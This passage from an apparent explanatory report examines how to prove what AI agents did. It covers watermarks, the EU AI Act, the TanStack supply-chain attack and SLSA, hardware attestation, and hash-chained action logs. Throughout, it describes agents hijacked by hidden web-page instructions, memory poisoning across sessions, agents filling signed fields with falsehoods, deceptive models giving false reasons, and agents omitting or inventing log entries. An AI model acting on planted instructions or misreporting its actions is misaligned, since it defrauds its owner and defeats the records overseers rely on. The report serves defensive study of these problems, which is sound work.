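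More basically, the mill can't verify any of these watermarks on its own. The verifier needs the secret key and a detailed log of the agent's actions. For AgentMark and AgentAnchor, the log must also include the probabilities of the actions the agent didn't take. The mill sees only the few steps that happen on its own site, and it can't safely be given the key, since anyone with it can produce the owner's mark. It would have to rely on the operator or a trusted third party, and an operator willing to help could more easily sign the log.

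Behavioural watermarks make more sense when the operator is the one who has been wronged. An and colleagues cite an estimate that one high-quality log of an agent solving a programming problem costs about $100 to produce. A competitor that copies thousands of these logs to train its own agent will remove any signature, but it can't easily remove a watermark carried by the choices the logs record.

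### Signed metadata and the EU's rules

The law so far focuses on content. Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format so that others can detect that it is artificial. This duty, like the disclosure duty in Article 50(1), has applied since 2 August 2026, but providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply.

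The Act requires the marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible, but it doesn't name a technique. A voluntary EU Code of Practice from June 2026 is more specific and pairs digitally signed metadata with watermarks.

The best-known standard for signed metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. When a program creates an image, it can attach a manifest, a set of statements about the image, for example that a generative model made it. The manifest also contains a hash of the image, and the program's maker signs the manifest. As with any signature, the maker's signature doesn't show that the statements are true.

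Using both signed metadata and watermarks helps because they fail in different ways. Signed metadata can hold a detailed record and is very hard to forge, but a screenshot does not copy it, and many websites strip it from uploaded files. A watermark can survive a screenshot because it is part of the picture, but it holds much less information, and detection is only statistical. A watermark can also include a reference number, which lets a verifier look up the manifest if it has been lost.

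Text benefits least from this arrangement. When someone copies a paragraph into an email or a review form, the metadata is lost and only the watermark remains. A watermark needs fairly long text and doesn't reliably survive paraphrasing, but much of what agents send to other people is short text.

The Act doesn't exempt open-source systems from Article 50, but a scammer who runs downloaded weights is unlikely to comply.

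Actions appear to fall outside Article 50(2), because it lists only audio, images, video and text. When the bakery's agent orders flour by email, the agent's provider has to mark the email because it is generated text. If the agent instead selects 200 kilograms from a menu on the mill's website and presses "buy", it generates none of the listed kinds of content, so the provider has nothing to mark.

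## The TanStack attack and build provenance

An agent that presses "buy" leaves no text to watermark, but the system it runs on can record the action and sign the record. Software developers already use such labels. Build services sign statements about the packages they produce. In May 2026, an attacker obtained genuine statements for 84 malicious releases.

### Signing a build

Programmers install much of their software as packages, which are ready-made code downloaded from a registry such as npm, the main one for JavaScript. A package usually differs from the source code its developers wrote. A build service, such as GitHub Actions, fetches the source and runs the project's workflow, a file of instructions for testing, building and publishing. So even someone who has read the source carefully has to trust that the package came from it.

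Build provenance is a signed statement of which source and which workflow produced a file. Suppose the mill's web developer publishes a package that bakeries' software can use to send orders. GitHub signs provenance through Sigstore, an open-source signing project. Based on Sigstore's *Overview*, a release works roughly like this:

1. GitHub Actions starts the workflow and gives it an identity token, a short-lived credential that names the mill's repository and the workflow.
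2. Signing software creates a new key pair and sends the public key and the token to Sigstore's certificate authority.
3. The authority checks the token and issues a short-lived certificate that ties the key to that workflow.
4. The software signs the provenance, which includes the package's hash, and then discards the secret key.
5. The hash, the signature and the certificate go into a public transparency log.

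The bakery's operator can check the signature, the certificate and the log entry before installing the package. The operator also has to check that the certificate names the mill's workflow, since anyone can get a valid certificate for their own workflow.

With this design, the mill has no long-lived signing key to steal. But anyone who holds a valid identity token can get a genuine signature in the workflow's name.

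### Build Levels 2 and 3

How far such a signature can be trusted depends on who could have influenced it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry framework that grades build provenance.

| Build Level | What it requires | What it mainly protects against |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Provenance exists, though it may be unsigned | Mistakes |
| 2 | A hosted build service generates and signs the provenance | Tampering after the build |
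| 3 | The build can't reach the signing secrets, and builds can't influence one another | Tampering during the build |

A build service has two parts. The service's staff run the control plane, which starts each build, and the project's own instructions run in the build environment. At Level 2, the service must have some safeguard that keeps projects from tampering with their provenance, but SLSA sets no minimum strength for it. According to the specification, forging Level 2 provenance takes a deliberate attack, "though this may be easy to perform". The specification describes this level as a deterrent to people with something to lose, such as employees who could be fired.

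At Level 3, each build must start in a fresh environment. Builds may share a cache (files kept to save time), but the output must be identical whether or not a build uses the cache.

Level 2 is still useful because a fraudster who publishes an imitation of the mill's package can't get provenance that names the mill's repository. An operator who checks for that name will reject the imitation.

### Genuine provenance for malicious packages

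TanStack is a family of open-source JavaScript libraries for building web applications. On 11 May 2026, between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* reports that one of the packages has more than 12 million downloads a week. The malware stole credentials and used them to spread. It reached more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral.

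The attacker got code to run with TanStack's own privileges by proposing a change to the project. That code altered files in a cache that the release workflow also used. When the workflow next ran, it loaded the altered files, and the attacker's code copied the workflow's identity token. That token was enough to publish packages on npm and have them signed.

All the malicious packages carried valid provenance with the correct repository, workflow and branch. The provenance was accurate because TanStack's real release workflow had been running on GitHub's servers, whereas VS Code's label was false when it credited Copilot for human work. But the provenance statement had no field for what the attacker had done inside the workflow.

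### Whether Level 3 failed

The security company StepSecurity analysed the attack and said the packages carried valid Level 3 provenance. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) called the attack the first documented case of npm malware with provenance at that level and advised readers to stop trusting provenance alone.

The SLSA project replied that the signatures were valid but the level was wrong. npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2. The attack depended on one build altering a cache that another used, on the attacker's code carrying over into the later build, and on that build having access to the signing identity. Level 3 forbids all of these, so a platform that met it would have blocked this route. (The reply ends with a self-declared label, a note that Claude helped write it.)

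The reply that the product never really met the standard holds up, though it deserves some suspicion because defenders of any standard can say the same after a failure. The specification forbids cache poisoning by name, and GitHub's own documentation, *Artifact attestations*, rates the company's attestations at Level 2 unless the project takes further steps.

The confusion is also understandable because the same GitHub page promises "unfalsifiable" provenance, while SLSA requires provenance to be unforgeable only at Level 3. An early draft of SLSA called that requirement "non-falsifiable". A valid signature also doesn't establish which level a build meets. Under SLSA's model, someone has to assess the build platform, and verifiers then trust its signatures up to the level the assessment supports. A developer who saw valid provenance on a TanStack package that evening would have needed to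 know how GitHub isolates its builds to judge how far to trust that provenance.

The two sides disagree much less about what users should conclude. StepSecurity said provenance confirms which pipeline produced a package, "not whether the pipeline was behaving as intended". The SLSA project agrees, and it doesn't limit the point to Level 2.

### What no level can show

The SLSA project concedes that once an attacker's code is running inside a trusted workflow, no policy applied to the resulting attestation can repair the damage, because "the evidence is accurate, but the build was not what the producer intended." Level 3 makes it much harder for outside code to get in from another build or to take the signing identity, but it doesn't stop a project from running dangerous code in its own release. The specification guarantees only that "a well-intentioned build runs securely". The setting that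 first let the attacker run code at TanStack is outside SLSA's scope, and attackers can also use such settings for other purposes, such as stealing publishing passwords.

Even at Level 3, the build service can identify which workflow it ran but may have to rely on that workflow, which the project writes, for the hash of the finished file. This matters less than it might seem, because whoever controls the workflow could make it produce any file anyway.

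A second attack, on 1 June, seems to have used a method that isolation doesn't prevent. According to getcommit.dev's *OIDC Provenance Didn’t Save TanStack or Red Hat*, an attacker took over a GitHub account, added commits and triggered the existing release process for 32 packages from the software company Red Hat. These packages also had valid attestations. If the report is right, the attacker didn't need to reach the signing identity or poison a cache, because the malicious code was already in the source that the build service was given.

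### Four remedies

The SLSA project's first recommendation is isolated signing, in which the signer observes the build from outside and uses a key that the build can't reach. On GitHub, a project can do this by handing its build to a shared workflow written by someone else. SLSA points out that the project must then trust whoever controls that workflow. This is still an improvement if one careful team maintains a workflow that hundreds of projects would otherwise write for themselves, but the shared workflow is also a more valuable target for attackers.

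Since June 2026, GitHub has restricted less trusted workflows from changing cached files that other workflows use, which closes the attack's path through the cache. This change alone doesn't stop a build from reaching the identity token.

Isolated signing also works only if someone refuses packages that lack the right signature. Even if TanStack's signer had been isolated, an attacker with a publishing credential could have released the same malware without provenance, and anyone who didn't check would have installed it. Enforcement is easier for npm packages than for email because every package passes through one registry. If the registry rejected every release without the expected provenance, it would have complete mediation over what it distributes. SLSA suggests this check, which is probably the most practical answer to missing labels for software.

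The second remedy is a policy that sets which attestations to accept. All 84 malicious versions would have passed a rule that required the expected repository and workflow. SLSA's newer Source Track adds evidence about the source code, such as whether the required reviewers approved a change. A rule based on that evidence might have stopped the Red Hat packages. It would have done less to stop TanStack's, because the attacker's code came in through the cache and not through a reviewed change. Few users can check all this evidence for every package they rely on, so SLSA also allows a verifier to check it once and sign a summary, though users then have to trust the verifier.

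With independent rebuilding, another organisation builds the package from the same source on its own servers, which the poisoned cache can't affect. Users can install the rebuilder's copy or compare it with the original. Comparison works best when a build is reproducible, meaning that the same inputs always produce a bit-for-bit identical file. If the mill's developer and an independent rebuilder then get different hashes from the same source, they know that something has changed one of the files, without having to know in advance what to look for.

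That would have exposed the TanStack packages, assuming their builds are reproducible. It wouldn't catch malicious source code, because an honest rebuilder would produce the same malicious package from it. SLSA lists other limits. Some builds are hard to make reproducible, and companies may not want to give secret source code to outsiders. Rebuilders also have to be independent, since one flaw in build software they all use could let an attacker compromise every copy.

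Finally, SLSA recommends alerts on releases from failed runs. Both of the TanStack workflow runs that published malware ended in failure. The project's tests had found a problem, but the attacker's code had already published the packages. Standard provenance tools don't check whether the run succeeded. An alert whenever a package appears during a failed run would have flagged the attack within minutes.

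Outsiders found the malware after about 20 minutes, and TanStack acknowledged that it had no internal monitoring to catch it, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). Of the four remedies, the alert probably takes the least work to set up, but it is also the easiest to evade, because a more careful attacker would let the tests pass.

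GitHub has added two protections that don't depend on provenance. Since May 2026, maintainers can choose staged publishing, which holds a new npm release until someone approves it with a second login factor. Maintainers may start approving releases out of habit, but they would be unlikely to miss 84 unplanned ones. Since July, GitHub's Dependabot has also waited three days before proposing a routine update to a new version. The delay helps only if somebody examines the package in the meantime.

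### An agent that can reach its signer

SLSA wasn't written for AI agents, but its reason for separating Levels 2 and 3 applies to them. The build service signs a statement about a process that runs code it doesn't control. The bakery's operator does the same when its mail server signs the agent's email, because the operator can't fully predict what the model will do after reading a web page. The main Level 3 requirements translate roughly as follows:

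| Requirement for builds | Equivalent for the bakery's agent |
|---|---|
| The build can't reach the signing secrets | The agent can't read the mail server's key or obtain signatures on whatever it likes |
| The service generates or checks the contents of the provenance | The mail server fills in the label from its own records, not from the agent's account of what it did |
| One build can't alter what another uses | A session that reads untrusted web pages can't change what a later purchasing session relies on |

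Some operators of web agents move the key to a separate server, but this meets only part of the first requirement. If the bakery's agent has a password that makes the mail server sign any text the agent submits, an attacker who hijacks the agent can get text signed without having the key. The TanStack attacker similarly needed only the identity token.

The second requirement matters when a label contains more than the agent's name. Suppose the operator adds a field showing whether the owner requested the order, and the agent's software fills it in. If a hidden instruction has taken over the agent, the agent can enter "yes", and the mail server will sign it. The operator could instead have the server look up the owner's request. The server could then confirm that the owner had asked the agent to restock, but not that the owner wanted 2,000 kilograms.

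Agents that keep notes between sessions are vulnerable to an attack much like cache poisoning. On Sunday, the bakery's agent compares flour prices and reads a page that falsely claims the mill's minimum order is now 2,000 kilograms. It saves the claim as a useful fact. On Monday, a new session reads the note, opens no web pages and orders 2,000 kilograms. The owner did not intend this order, even though the key was out of reach, the mail server recorded everything correctly, and the label names the right agent.

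This problem is harder to solve for agents than for builds. SLSA can require that a cache make no difference to the output, because a cache exists only to save time. An agent's notes are meant to change what it does, so they can never meet that requirement. The operator can follow GitHub's example and stop sessions that read untrusted pages from writing notes that purchasing sessions use, but the purchasing sessions would then miss some accurate information, such as a change in the mill's minimum order.

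Alerts on failed runs are easier to adapt to AI actions. The operator could raise an alarm whenever an order goes out during a session that ends in an error or that the owner never started. Neither check requires working out why the model acted.

### Actions that nobody can rebuild

Independent rebuilding is the strongest of these remedies against a compromised build service, but it mostly doesn't work for agents. A reproducible build starts from fixed source and always produces the same file. The bakery's agent generates text partly at random, reads web pages that may change between runs, and may run on a model that its provider has since updated. A second, untampered run might pick another mill or delivery day, so a difference between the two runs would not reveal tampering. If the second run had working email access, it might also place a duplicate flour order.

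The operator could save everything the model read and the random numbers used in choosing its words, then later run the same model on that record with its tools disconnected. If the software and hardware are controlled carefully enough, the rerun might produce the same order. A match would be good evidence that the model wrote the order after reading those pages.

But if one of the pages contained a hidden instruction to buy 2,000 kilograms, a faithful rerun would produce the same order, just as a rebuilder would reproduce a package from malicious source. Reviewers can at least read a package's source and argue about whether each line belongs there. For the bakery's order, the closest equivalent to source code is the owner's instruction to restock. The owner didn't specify a quantity or a mill, so many different orders would have been faithful to that instruction.

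## Hardware attestation of the machine an agent runs on

Nobody can reliably reproduce the bakery's order by rerunning the agent, so the mill might ask for evidence of what was running when the agent placed it. The operator's own log can't provide that evidence. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, considers an operator who has promised to run a particular audited model. The operator's software signs a record of each action, who authorised it and what resulted. If the operator switches to a cheaper model or turns off a safety filter, the software can keep producing the same kind of record with valid signatures.

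Sokolov compares such a record to a logbook kept by an aircraft's crew. A flight recorder is better evidence because its manufacturer seals it and an independent investigator opens it. Sokolov proposes a similar arrangement for the agent's machine. A chip that the operator didn't make reports which software the machine loaded, an outside party checks the report, and the agent's record refers to the result.

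### From challenge to result

The chip in this design is a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). It holds a secret attestation key, which software on the machine can ask it to use but can't read. It also has registers that record what the machine has loaded since it started. Software can't set a register to a value of its choice. It can only add a measurement, usually the hash of a program, by this rule:

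```
new value = H(old value || measurement)
```

H is a hash function, and || joins two pieces of data. The final value depends on every measurement and on their order.

Each program measures the next one, by recording a hash of it, before starting it. Code in permanent memory measures the bootloader, the bootloader measures the operating system, and the operating system can measure the agent's software. If the operator alters the logging code, the operating system records a different hash before that code runs, and the code can't erase it. The operator could alter the operating system to record a false hash, but the bootloader would already have measured the altered version.

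The IETF's general architecture for such checks, which Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues set out in *RFC 9334*, gives each party a role. The machine that has to prove its state is the attester. The verifier has a narrower job than in the schemes where the mill checks a signature itself, because it only judges the evidence. The relying party, here the mill, decides what to do with that judgement. Adapted to a flour order, Sokolov's design would work roughly like this:

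1. The agent's machine contacts the verifier, which replies with a fresh random nonce as a challenge.
2. The agent writes its order, and the logging software records it.
3. The logging software hashes the recorded order together with the nonce and passes the hash to the chip.
4. The chip signs that hash and its register values with the attestation key. This signed statement is called a quote.
5. The verifier checks the signature, relying on the chip's manufacturer to vouch that the key belongs to a genuine chip. It recomputes the hash from the record and its own nonce. It also compares the registers with reference values, the measurements it expects from approved software.
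6. The verifier signs an attestation result and returns it.
7. The logging software stores the result's identifier and hash in the record, then sends the order and the result to the mill.

The last step lets an auditor find the check for a particular order months later. The mill never has to see the quote. This is useful because raw evidence can reveal that a machine runs a weak version of its firmware, which Birkholz and colleagues warn helps attackers choose targets.

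Sokolov tested the core of the design with a software emulation of a TPM, an invented action record and a simple checking program in place of a full verifier.

| What changed | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Attested |
| The machine had loaded a different model, represented by a different hash | Contested |
| Someone answered a new challenge with an old quote | Expired |
| Someone put a different outcome under a genuine quote | Rejected before any verdict |

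These verdicts concern only the machine. A separate verdict covers whether the record shows valid authorisation, so an order can be both authorised and contested. An ordinary log wouldn't show that combination, because the record looks valid even though the machine wasn't running what the operator said it was.

The test shows that the steps fit together, but not that real hardware would resist an attacker, since an emulated chip is just another program. Sokolov acknowledges that the mechanism is old. Intel's SGX, an earlier processor technology, already let software attach its own data to a hardware report. The new part is using that feature for an agent's action record.

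### Why the timing matters

An operator could save a quote, switch models and send the saved quote with later orders. The challenge nonce prevents this only if the verifier checks that the quote contains the same nonce. Sokolov's follow-up, *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (2026), found that Veraison, an established open-source verifier, did not make this check.

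Veraison rejected a quote with a changed outcome and another with one altered byte, but it accepted an old quote in a new session. It had issued a new nonce and repeated it in its signed result, so anyone reading the result would have assumed that Veraison had compared that nonce with the one in the quote. Neither of Veraison's two TPM schemes made this comparison, though the three schemes for other hardware that Sokolov examined did. After a small fix, Veraison rejected the old quote. Sokolov reported the problem in June 2026, and in July a contributor proposed a change that makes the quote's nonce available for comparison.

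The follow-up also moved the outcome's hash into a register, which Veraison compared with a value stored in advance. That was fine for a test in which Sokolov knew the outcome beforehand, but nobody can store the right value for a real flour order before the agent has chosen the mill and quantity. Hashing the order with the nonce, as in the first experiment, avoids this problem because the verifier can recompute the hash from whatever record it receives.

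A correct nonce shows that the chip signed the quote after the challenge, but the measurements in the quote may be much older. If the machine started at six and an attacker took over a running program at eight, the registers might not change, in which case a quote from nine would not reveal the attack. Birkholz and colleagues add that a machine's state can change immediately after it produces evidence. They treat this as unavoidable and aim only for evidence recent enough for the decision that relies on it.

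The chip signs whatever hash it receives. An operator could therefore have an unapproved model on a second machine write the order, copy the order to the approved machine and request a quote there. The registers would match and the nonce would be fresh, so the verdict would be "attested". To prevent this, the approved software must be the only software on the machine that can request a quote, and it must record only orders that its own model produced. Someone must study the software to confirm both properties before its measurements become reference values. SLSA's isolation levels for builds address the same concern. The TanStack attacker, for example, needed only a way to obtain signatures.

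### What the measurements cover

A TPM reports on software that the machine's administrator can still interfere with. In a trusted execution environment (TEE), the processor isolates a program or a whole virtual machine from everything else on the computer, so that an administrator can't read its memory or change its code. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP do this for virtual machines.

A TEE's report gives limited information about an agent. According to Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation*, these reports cover the bootloader, the hardware and firmware configuration, and other events logged during start-up. Either a dedicated hardware module or a software version of a TPM signs them, depending on the technology. Programs that start later are harder to measure. Edgeless Systems, which sells confidential computing software, notes in its documentation that these measurements vary from run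 to run on Linux, so a verifier can't compare the register that holds them with one fixed value and has to check a log instead.

Large models run mostly on AI accelerators such as graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own hardware and software, so a report about the main processor doesn't cover them. In Edgeless Systems' design, the virtual machine resets the GPU, requests separate evidence from it and sends that evidence to a verification service run by NVIDIA, the GPU's maker. The model can use the GPU only after the check succeeds.

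| Part of the bakery's agent | Does the measurement cover it? |
|---|---|
| Firmware and start-up software | Normally |
| Agent software and logging code | If the system image or a later measurement includes them |
| Model weights | Only if the operator arranges to have them hashed |
| The operator's instructions and the list of tools | Only if the operator arranges it |
| Web pages the agent reads | No, because they arrive later |

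A matching hash of the weights identifies the trained model but not the configured agent. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), a proposed framework for managing machine identities, describes trusted execution environments (TEEs) as able to attest the agent's software, weights and execution context together. TEEs can do this, but Sokolov points out that not all deployments currently measure the weights. A mill that receives an "attested" result needs to know which of these items the reference values include.

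### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Companies were using attested AI servers commercially by late 2026, mainly to protect users' data. Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles requests too demanding for an iPhone. It originally ran only on Apple's chips in Apple's data centres. In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that the most demanding tasks, including agents' use of tools, would also run in Google's data centres, on Intel processors with TDX and NVIDIA GPUs. Apple planned to phase in all the protections over a summer preview.

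In the IETF's terms, Google's server is the attester and the iPhone is the relying party. The phone trusts a server only if it runs software that Apple has cryptographically approved. Apple writes that software and Google owns the machines, so the check protects the user against changes by Google. Apple also took precautions against a failure of the hardware:

- For parts that could leak user data, the evidence depends on at least two independent vendors. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) explains that an attacker who compromised Intel, NVIDIA or Google alone therefore couldn't break the chain.
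- An append-only ledger lists all the Google hardware in the service.
- Apple publishes the software for inspection. Google's engineers Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, add that the two companies built an open-source version of the software that hosts the virtual machines.

Third-party apps can also use Apple's Private Cloud Compute. The meeting assistant Hedy AI began offering it to iPhone users when iOS 27 launched in September, according to Scott (2026), in *Hedy AI Brings Apple (NASDAQ*.

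Google has a comparable service. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) says that the company's servers check one another before they exchange user data, and that clients connect only to servers that have passed. Google published hashes of the server software, but at launch it was still planning to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence. Kerner's *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (2026) reports that the AI company Cohere announced a similar protection for business customers in September 2026. Cohere also plans to release its serving software so that auditors can confirm that it doesn't keep or leak data.

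None of this gives the mill a label. An iPhone user learns that the right software handled a request, but a shop that deals with the user's agent doesn't receive that proof. Apple also promises stateless computation, meaning that the servers keep nothing from a request once they have answered it, whereas an action record has to be kept to be useful. The record would have to be stored somewhere else, perhaps on the user's own device. Apple's service does show that attested hardware can run large models for a mass-market product, so cost and speed are no longer good reasons to dismiss Sokolov's proposal.

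### What the mill gains

Attestation is the first label the operator can supply that gives the mill real protection against that operator. The operator owns the key for an ordinary signature and can sign anything with it, but the chip holds the attestation key. The operator also can't silently replace the model or the logging code if the reference values cover them. Replacing either one changes the registers, and the verifier reports a mismatch. The same applies to an outside attacker who installs different software on the machine.

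This protection depends on who supplies the reference values. If the bakery's operator both writes the software and tells the verifier which measurements to expect, a good result shows only that the operator is running the software it chose. An auditor could examine the software and publish the values instead, but might miss something. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) stresses that attestation confirms the intended software is running but not that it is free of flaws or backdoors. Apple's service has had at least one serious flaw, and Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that a researcher at the security company received $150,000 for finding it. Attestation would have correctly reported the flawed version as approved until Apple withdrew it.

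Attestation also doesn't detect a deceptive model. The hash identifies the model's weights, so it is the same whether the model lies or tells the truth. If the model records a false reason for an order, the attested logging code stores that reason unchanged, just as the mail server would sign a false field that the agent had filled in.

An agent on other hardware presents no quote. Sokolov describes an adversary who may alter, replay or withhold evidence, but the tests cover only alteration and replay. No test of a quote could cover withholding, because there would be no quote to check. The bakery's operator could run approved software for routine orders and use an ordinary laptop for orders it doesn't want to account for. Refusing every order without a quote would again exclude human customers.

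### Keys taken from the hardware

Hardware attestation depends on the attestation key staying in the hardware. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack on current Intel and AMD server processors. They showed that an attacker with physical access could recover attestation keys from some machines that the vendors' systems still rated as fully trusted. NVIDIA's GPU attestation relies on those processors, and SecurityWeek reports that the researchers could break it too. With a stolen key, an attacker can sign quotes for software that never ran on protected hardware, and the verifier would accept them, as it would from any compromised signer.

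Intel (2025) replied that physical attacks of this type are outside what its products are designed to resist. AMD took the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and said it planned no mitigations. However, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists firmware updates from December 2025 for a different flaw that also required physical access, even though the company considered that attack out of scope.

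The vendors' position is consistent, but it doesn't cover some of the people customers most want protection from. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that a TEE can keep a cloud provider from seeing what its customers compute, yet the provider has physical access to the machines. The problem is worse for action records, because the operator has a motive to falsify the bakery's records and, if it owns the server, has unlimited time to tamper with it.

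The machine's location therefore becomes part of the evidence. Birkholz and colleagues note that a verifier may choose to trust particular devices in a secure building instead of every device a manufacturer has made. If the bakery's agent runs at a large cloud company, the operator would need that company's help to get at the chip, or would have to break in. A verifier could also keep a list of accepted machines, as Apple does with its hardware ledger, so that an attacker couldn't buy a second-hand server, extract its key and use it. Neither measure helps if the cloud company itself is dishonest. Some attacks also don't require physical access to the machine. Tom's Hardware reported a later flaw in AMD systems that would let a malicious cloud host forge attestation reports.

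A key protected against everyone except a skilled intruder is more than adequate for a $200 flour order, but it is a weaker basis for settling a dispute over millions of dollars with the company that owns the server.

### Web Environment Integrity

If the mill wanted a quote with every order, it would have to demand one from people's own computers. Google proposed a similar system in 2023, called Web Environment Integrity, which Wiser (2023) announced in *Intent to Prototype*. A website could ask a browser for a token in which an attester vouched for the device and software in use. 9to5Google's *Chrome not proceeding with Web Integrity API* recounts one argument for the proposal, that websites often need to know whether they can trust a visitor's software, including whether it truthfully reports that a human is present.

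One of the first replies on the developers' mailing list objected that the scheme would give site owners great power over their visitors. Suppose a baker orders flour with a browser that a friend has modified to enlarge the text. No attester recognises the modified browser's hash, so the mill's site refuses the order, although the baker is human and has done nothing wrong. The developers of a new browser would also have to persuade attesters to recognise it before it could gain any users. Many critics compared the scheme to DRM, the software locks that restrict how people use films and music they have bought.

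Google dropped the proposal in November 2023 and turned to a narrower experiment with web pages embedded in Android apps. Attestation of users' devices continued in other forms. *Google bins integrity API* (2023) notes that Apple had already shipped Private Access Tokens and that Google offers app developers its Play Integrity service. The article describes Apple's scheme as less worrying because Safari has a much smaller share of the browser market than Chrome. This seems broadly right, since a site that refused every visitor without an Apple token would lose most of its customers, while one that required a Chrome token might decide it could accept losing the rest.

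Supporters of attested agents can reply that nobody needs to inspect the baker's laptop. In Private Cloud Compute, the server proves its state to the user's phone, the reverse of Google's proposal. The bakery's operator could similarly attest the server the agent runs on, and the owner could instruct the agent from any device. If the verifier forwards only a result, the mill doesn't have to learn which machine the agent ran on. Birkholz and colleagues mention attestation methods that, like anonymous credentials, hide which approved device is responding.

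This answers the objection only for people who use a hosted agent. An agent in the customer's browser, such as Perplexity's Assistant, acts from the customer's computer, so attesting only Perplexity's servers would leave out the software that clicks the buttons. A hobbyist who runs an open model at home would need special hardware and a verifier willing to approve home-made software. A mill that accepts unattested orders from people also still can't tell which of those orders came from an agent. A shop trying to close that gap would end up demanding proof from everyone's device, which is the idea Web Environment Integrity started from.

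Attestation is much easier to defend when operators offer it in return for better terms. *RFC 9334* allows a system that can't prove its state to receive reduced access instead of none. A flour mill, for example, could take orders from anyone who pays in advance, and extend 30 days' credit to operators whose attested records would help settle a dispute. A baker with an unusual browser could still buy flour, and operators would have a commercial reason to attest their servers.

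## Receipts signed by the services an agent calls

Attested logging code makes an operator's records harder to falsify, but the operator still keeps them. When the bakery's agent orders flour, the mill could keep its own record of the order. If the mill signs that record and the bakery's owner can find it, the owner can check what the agent did without trusting the agent or its operator.

### Records from the agent's own side

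Owners rarely have such a second account today. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, had a language model examine the source code of sixteen agent frameworks. In all of them, only the harness, the software that calls tools for the model, wrote the record. Thirteen kept nothing that an outsider could check without trusting the harness, and the other three kept only a log that the harness wrote.

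These records can have gaps even when nobody is dishonest. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts only one tool call per reply. When the model sent several, SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither it nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, the record lacked calls that the model had tried to make, and nothing in it showed that they were missing.

Careful reading doesn't help much in detecting tampering. Dai and colleagues made one change to each of 115 records and asked readers whether anyone had tampered with them. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. People voting in groups of three flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals.

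### What a hash chain catches

The usual protection for a log is a hash chain, in which each entry's hash also covers the hash before it. Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, describe one for agents, in which an outside server signs the start and end of each session. For the bakery's agent, it might look like this:

```
h0 = H("session starts")                            signed by the server
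h1 = H("looked up prices at mill.example" || h0)
h2 = H("ordered 2,000 kg from mill.example" || h1)
h3 = H("told the owner: ordered 200 kg" || h2)      signed by the server
```

Suppose the operator later changes 2,000 to 200 to hide the size of the order. That changes h2, which changes h3, so the new h3 doesn't match the one the server signed.

| What the operator does | What a verifier finds |
|---|---|
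| Changes the order after the session | The links stop matching at that entry |
| Deletes the order after the session | The next link doesn't match |
| Cuts off the last entry, or rewrites the log and recomputes every link | The last link isn't the signed one; without an outside copy of it, nothing |
| Never logs the order | Nothing |

Keeping a copy of a log's latest hash elsewhere matters because anyone who alters the log can recompute its hashes. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a service that approves agents' tool calls from a separate machine and keeps a hash-chained log of its decisions. The paper acknowledges that someone with enough privileges could rewrite the entire log, and that only an outside copy of the latest hash would reveal this.

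A crash can also remove the newest entries. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, repeatedly crashed a similar service's database while it was set to confirm entries before saving them to disk. In five runs, the log lost seven decisions that the service had already sent out, and every chain still verified. With the database set to save first, Shaw caused 13 kinds of fault over 155,946 requests, and the log kept every decision that a client had received. The safer setting limited each customer to about 58 decisions a second on Shaw's laptop, which is more than a bakery would need. By default, though, if the service can't record a decision, the call goes ahead and the software only notes the gap, so customers also have to configure the service to block such calls.

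Hash chains don't help with the last row of the table, where the agent falsifies its record while writing it. Dai and colleagues had a coding agent leave out a reply from the model in 14 runs and invent a sentence in 14 others. The agent's own hash chain verified in all 28 runs. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a log that stores its hashes on a blockchain, lists completeness as a non-goal.

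Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that this limit is general. Any records that an audited party writes about itself would have exactly the same entries, signatures and hashes if the party had also done one forbidden thing and left it out. A check that reads only those records therefore can't establish that nothing forbidden happened, however good the cryptography is.

### Agent non-repudiation

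In security, non-repudiation means that a party can't later deny having acted. Keita and Homan extend the idea to agents. Someone first designates which actions count, such as tool calls, messages or changes to files. Every designated action must then have an entry that binds together:

- the agent that performed it
- its content, meaning the inputs and outputs observed at the time
- its position in the session.

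If anyone, including the agent or its operator, denies or alters any of these entries after the session, a verifier must be able to detect it and identify which entry is affected. If an agent starts helpers, the entries must also show which agent started which, so that nobody can attribute one agent's action to another.

Requiring an entry for every designated action is much stronger than requiring a hash chain. Keita and Homan require completeness "by construction", meaning that no designated action can take effect before its entry exists. This applies the principle of complete mediation to a log. Telling an agent to log its own actions doesn't qualify, since it could act and skip the entry.

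Their own software, K-Veritas, attaches a recorder to the point where the agent calls its tools. The recorder writes each entry before it lets the action proceed, and an outside server that sees only hashes signs the session. This should work against a deceptive model that can't get around the recorder.

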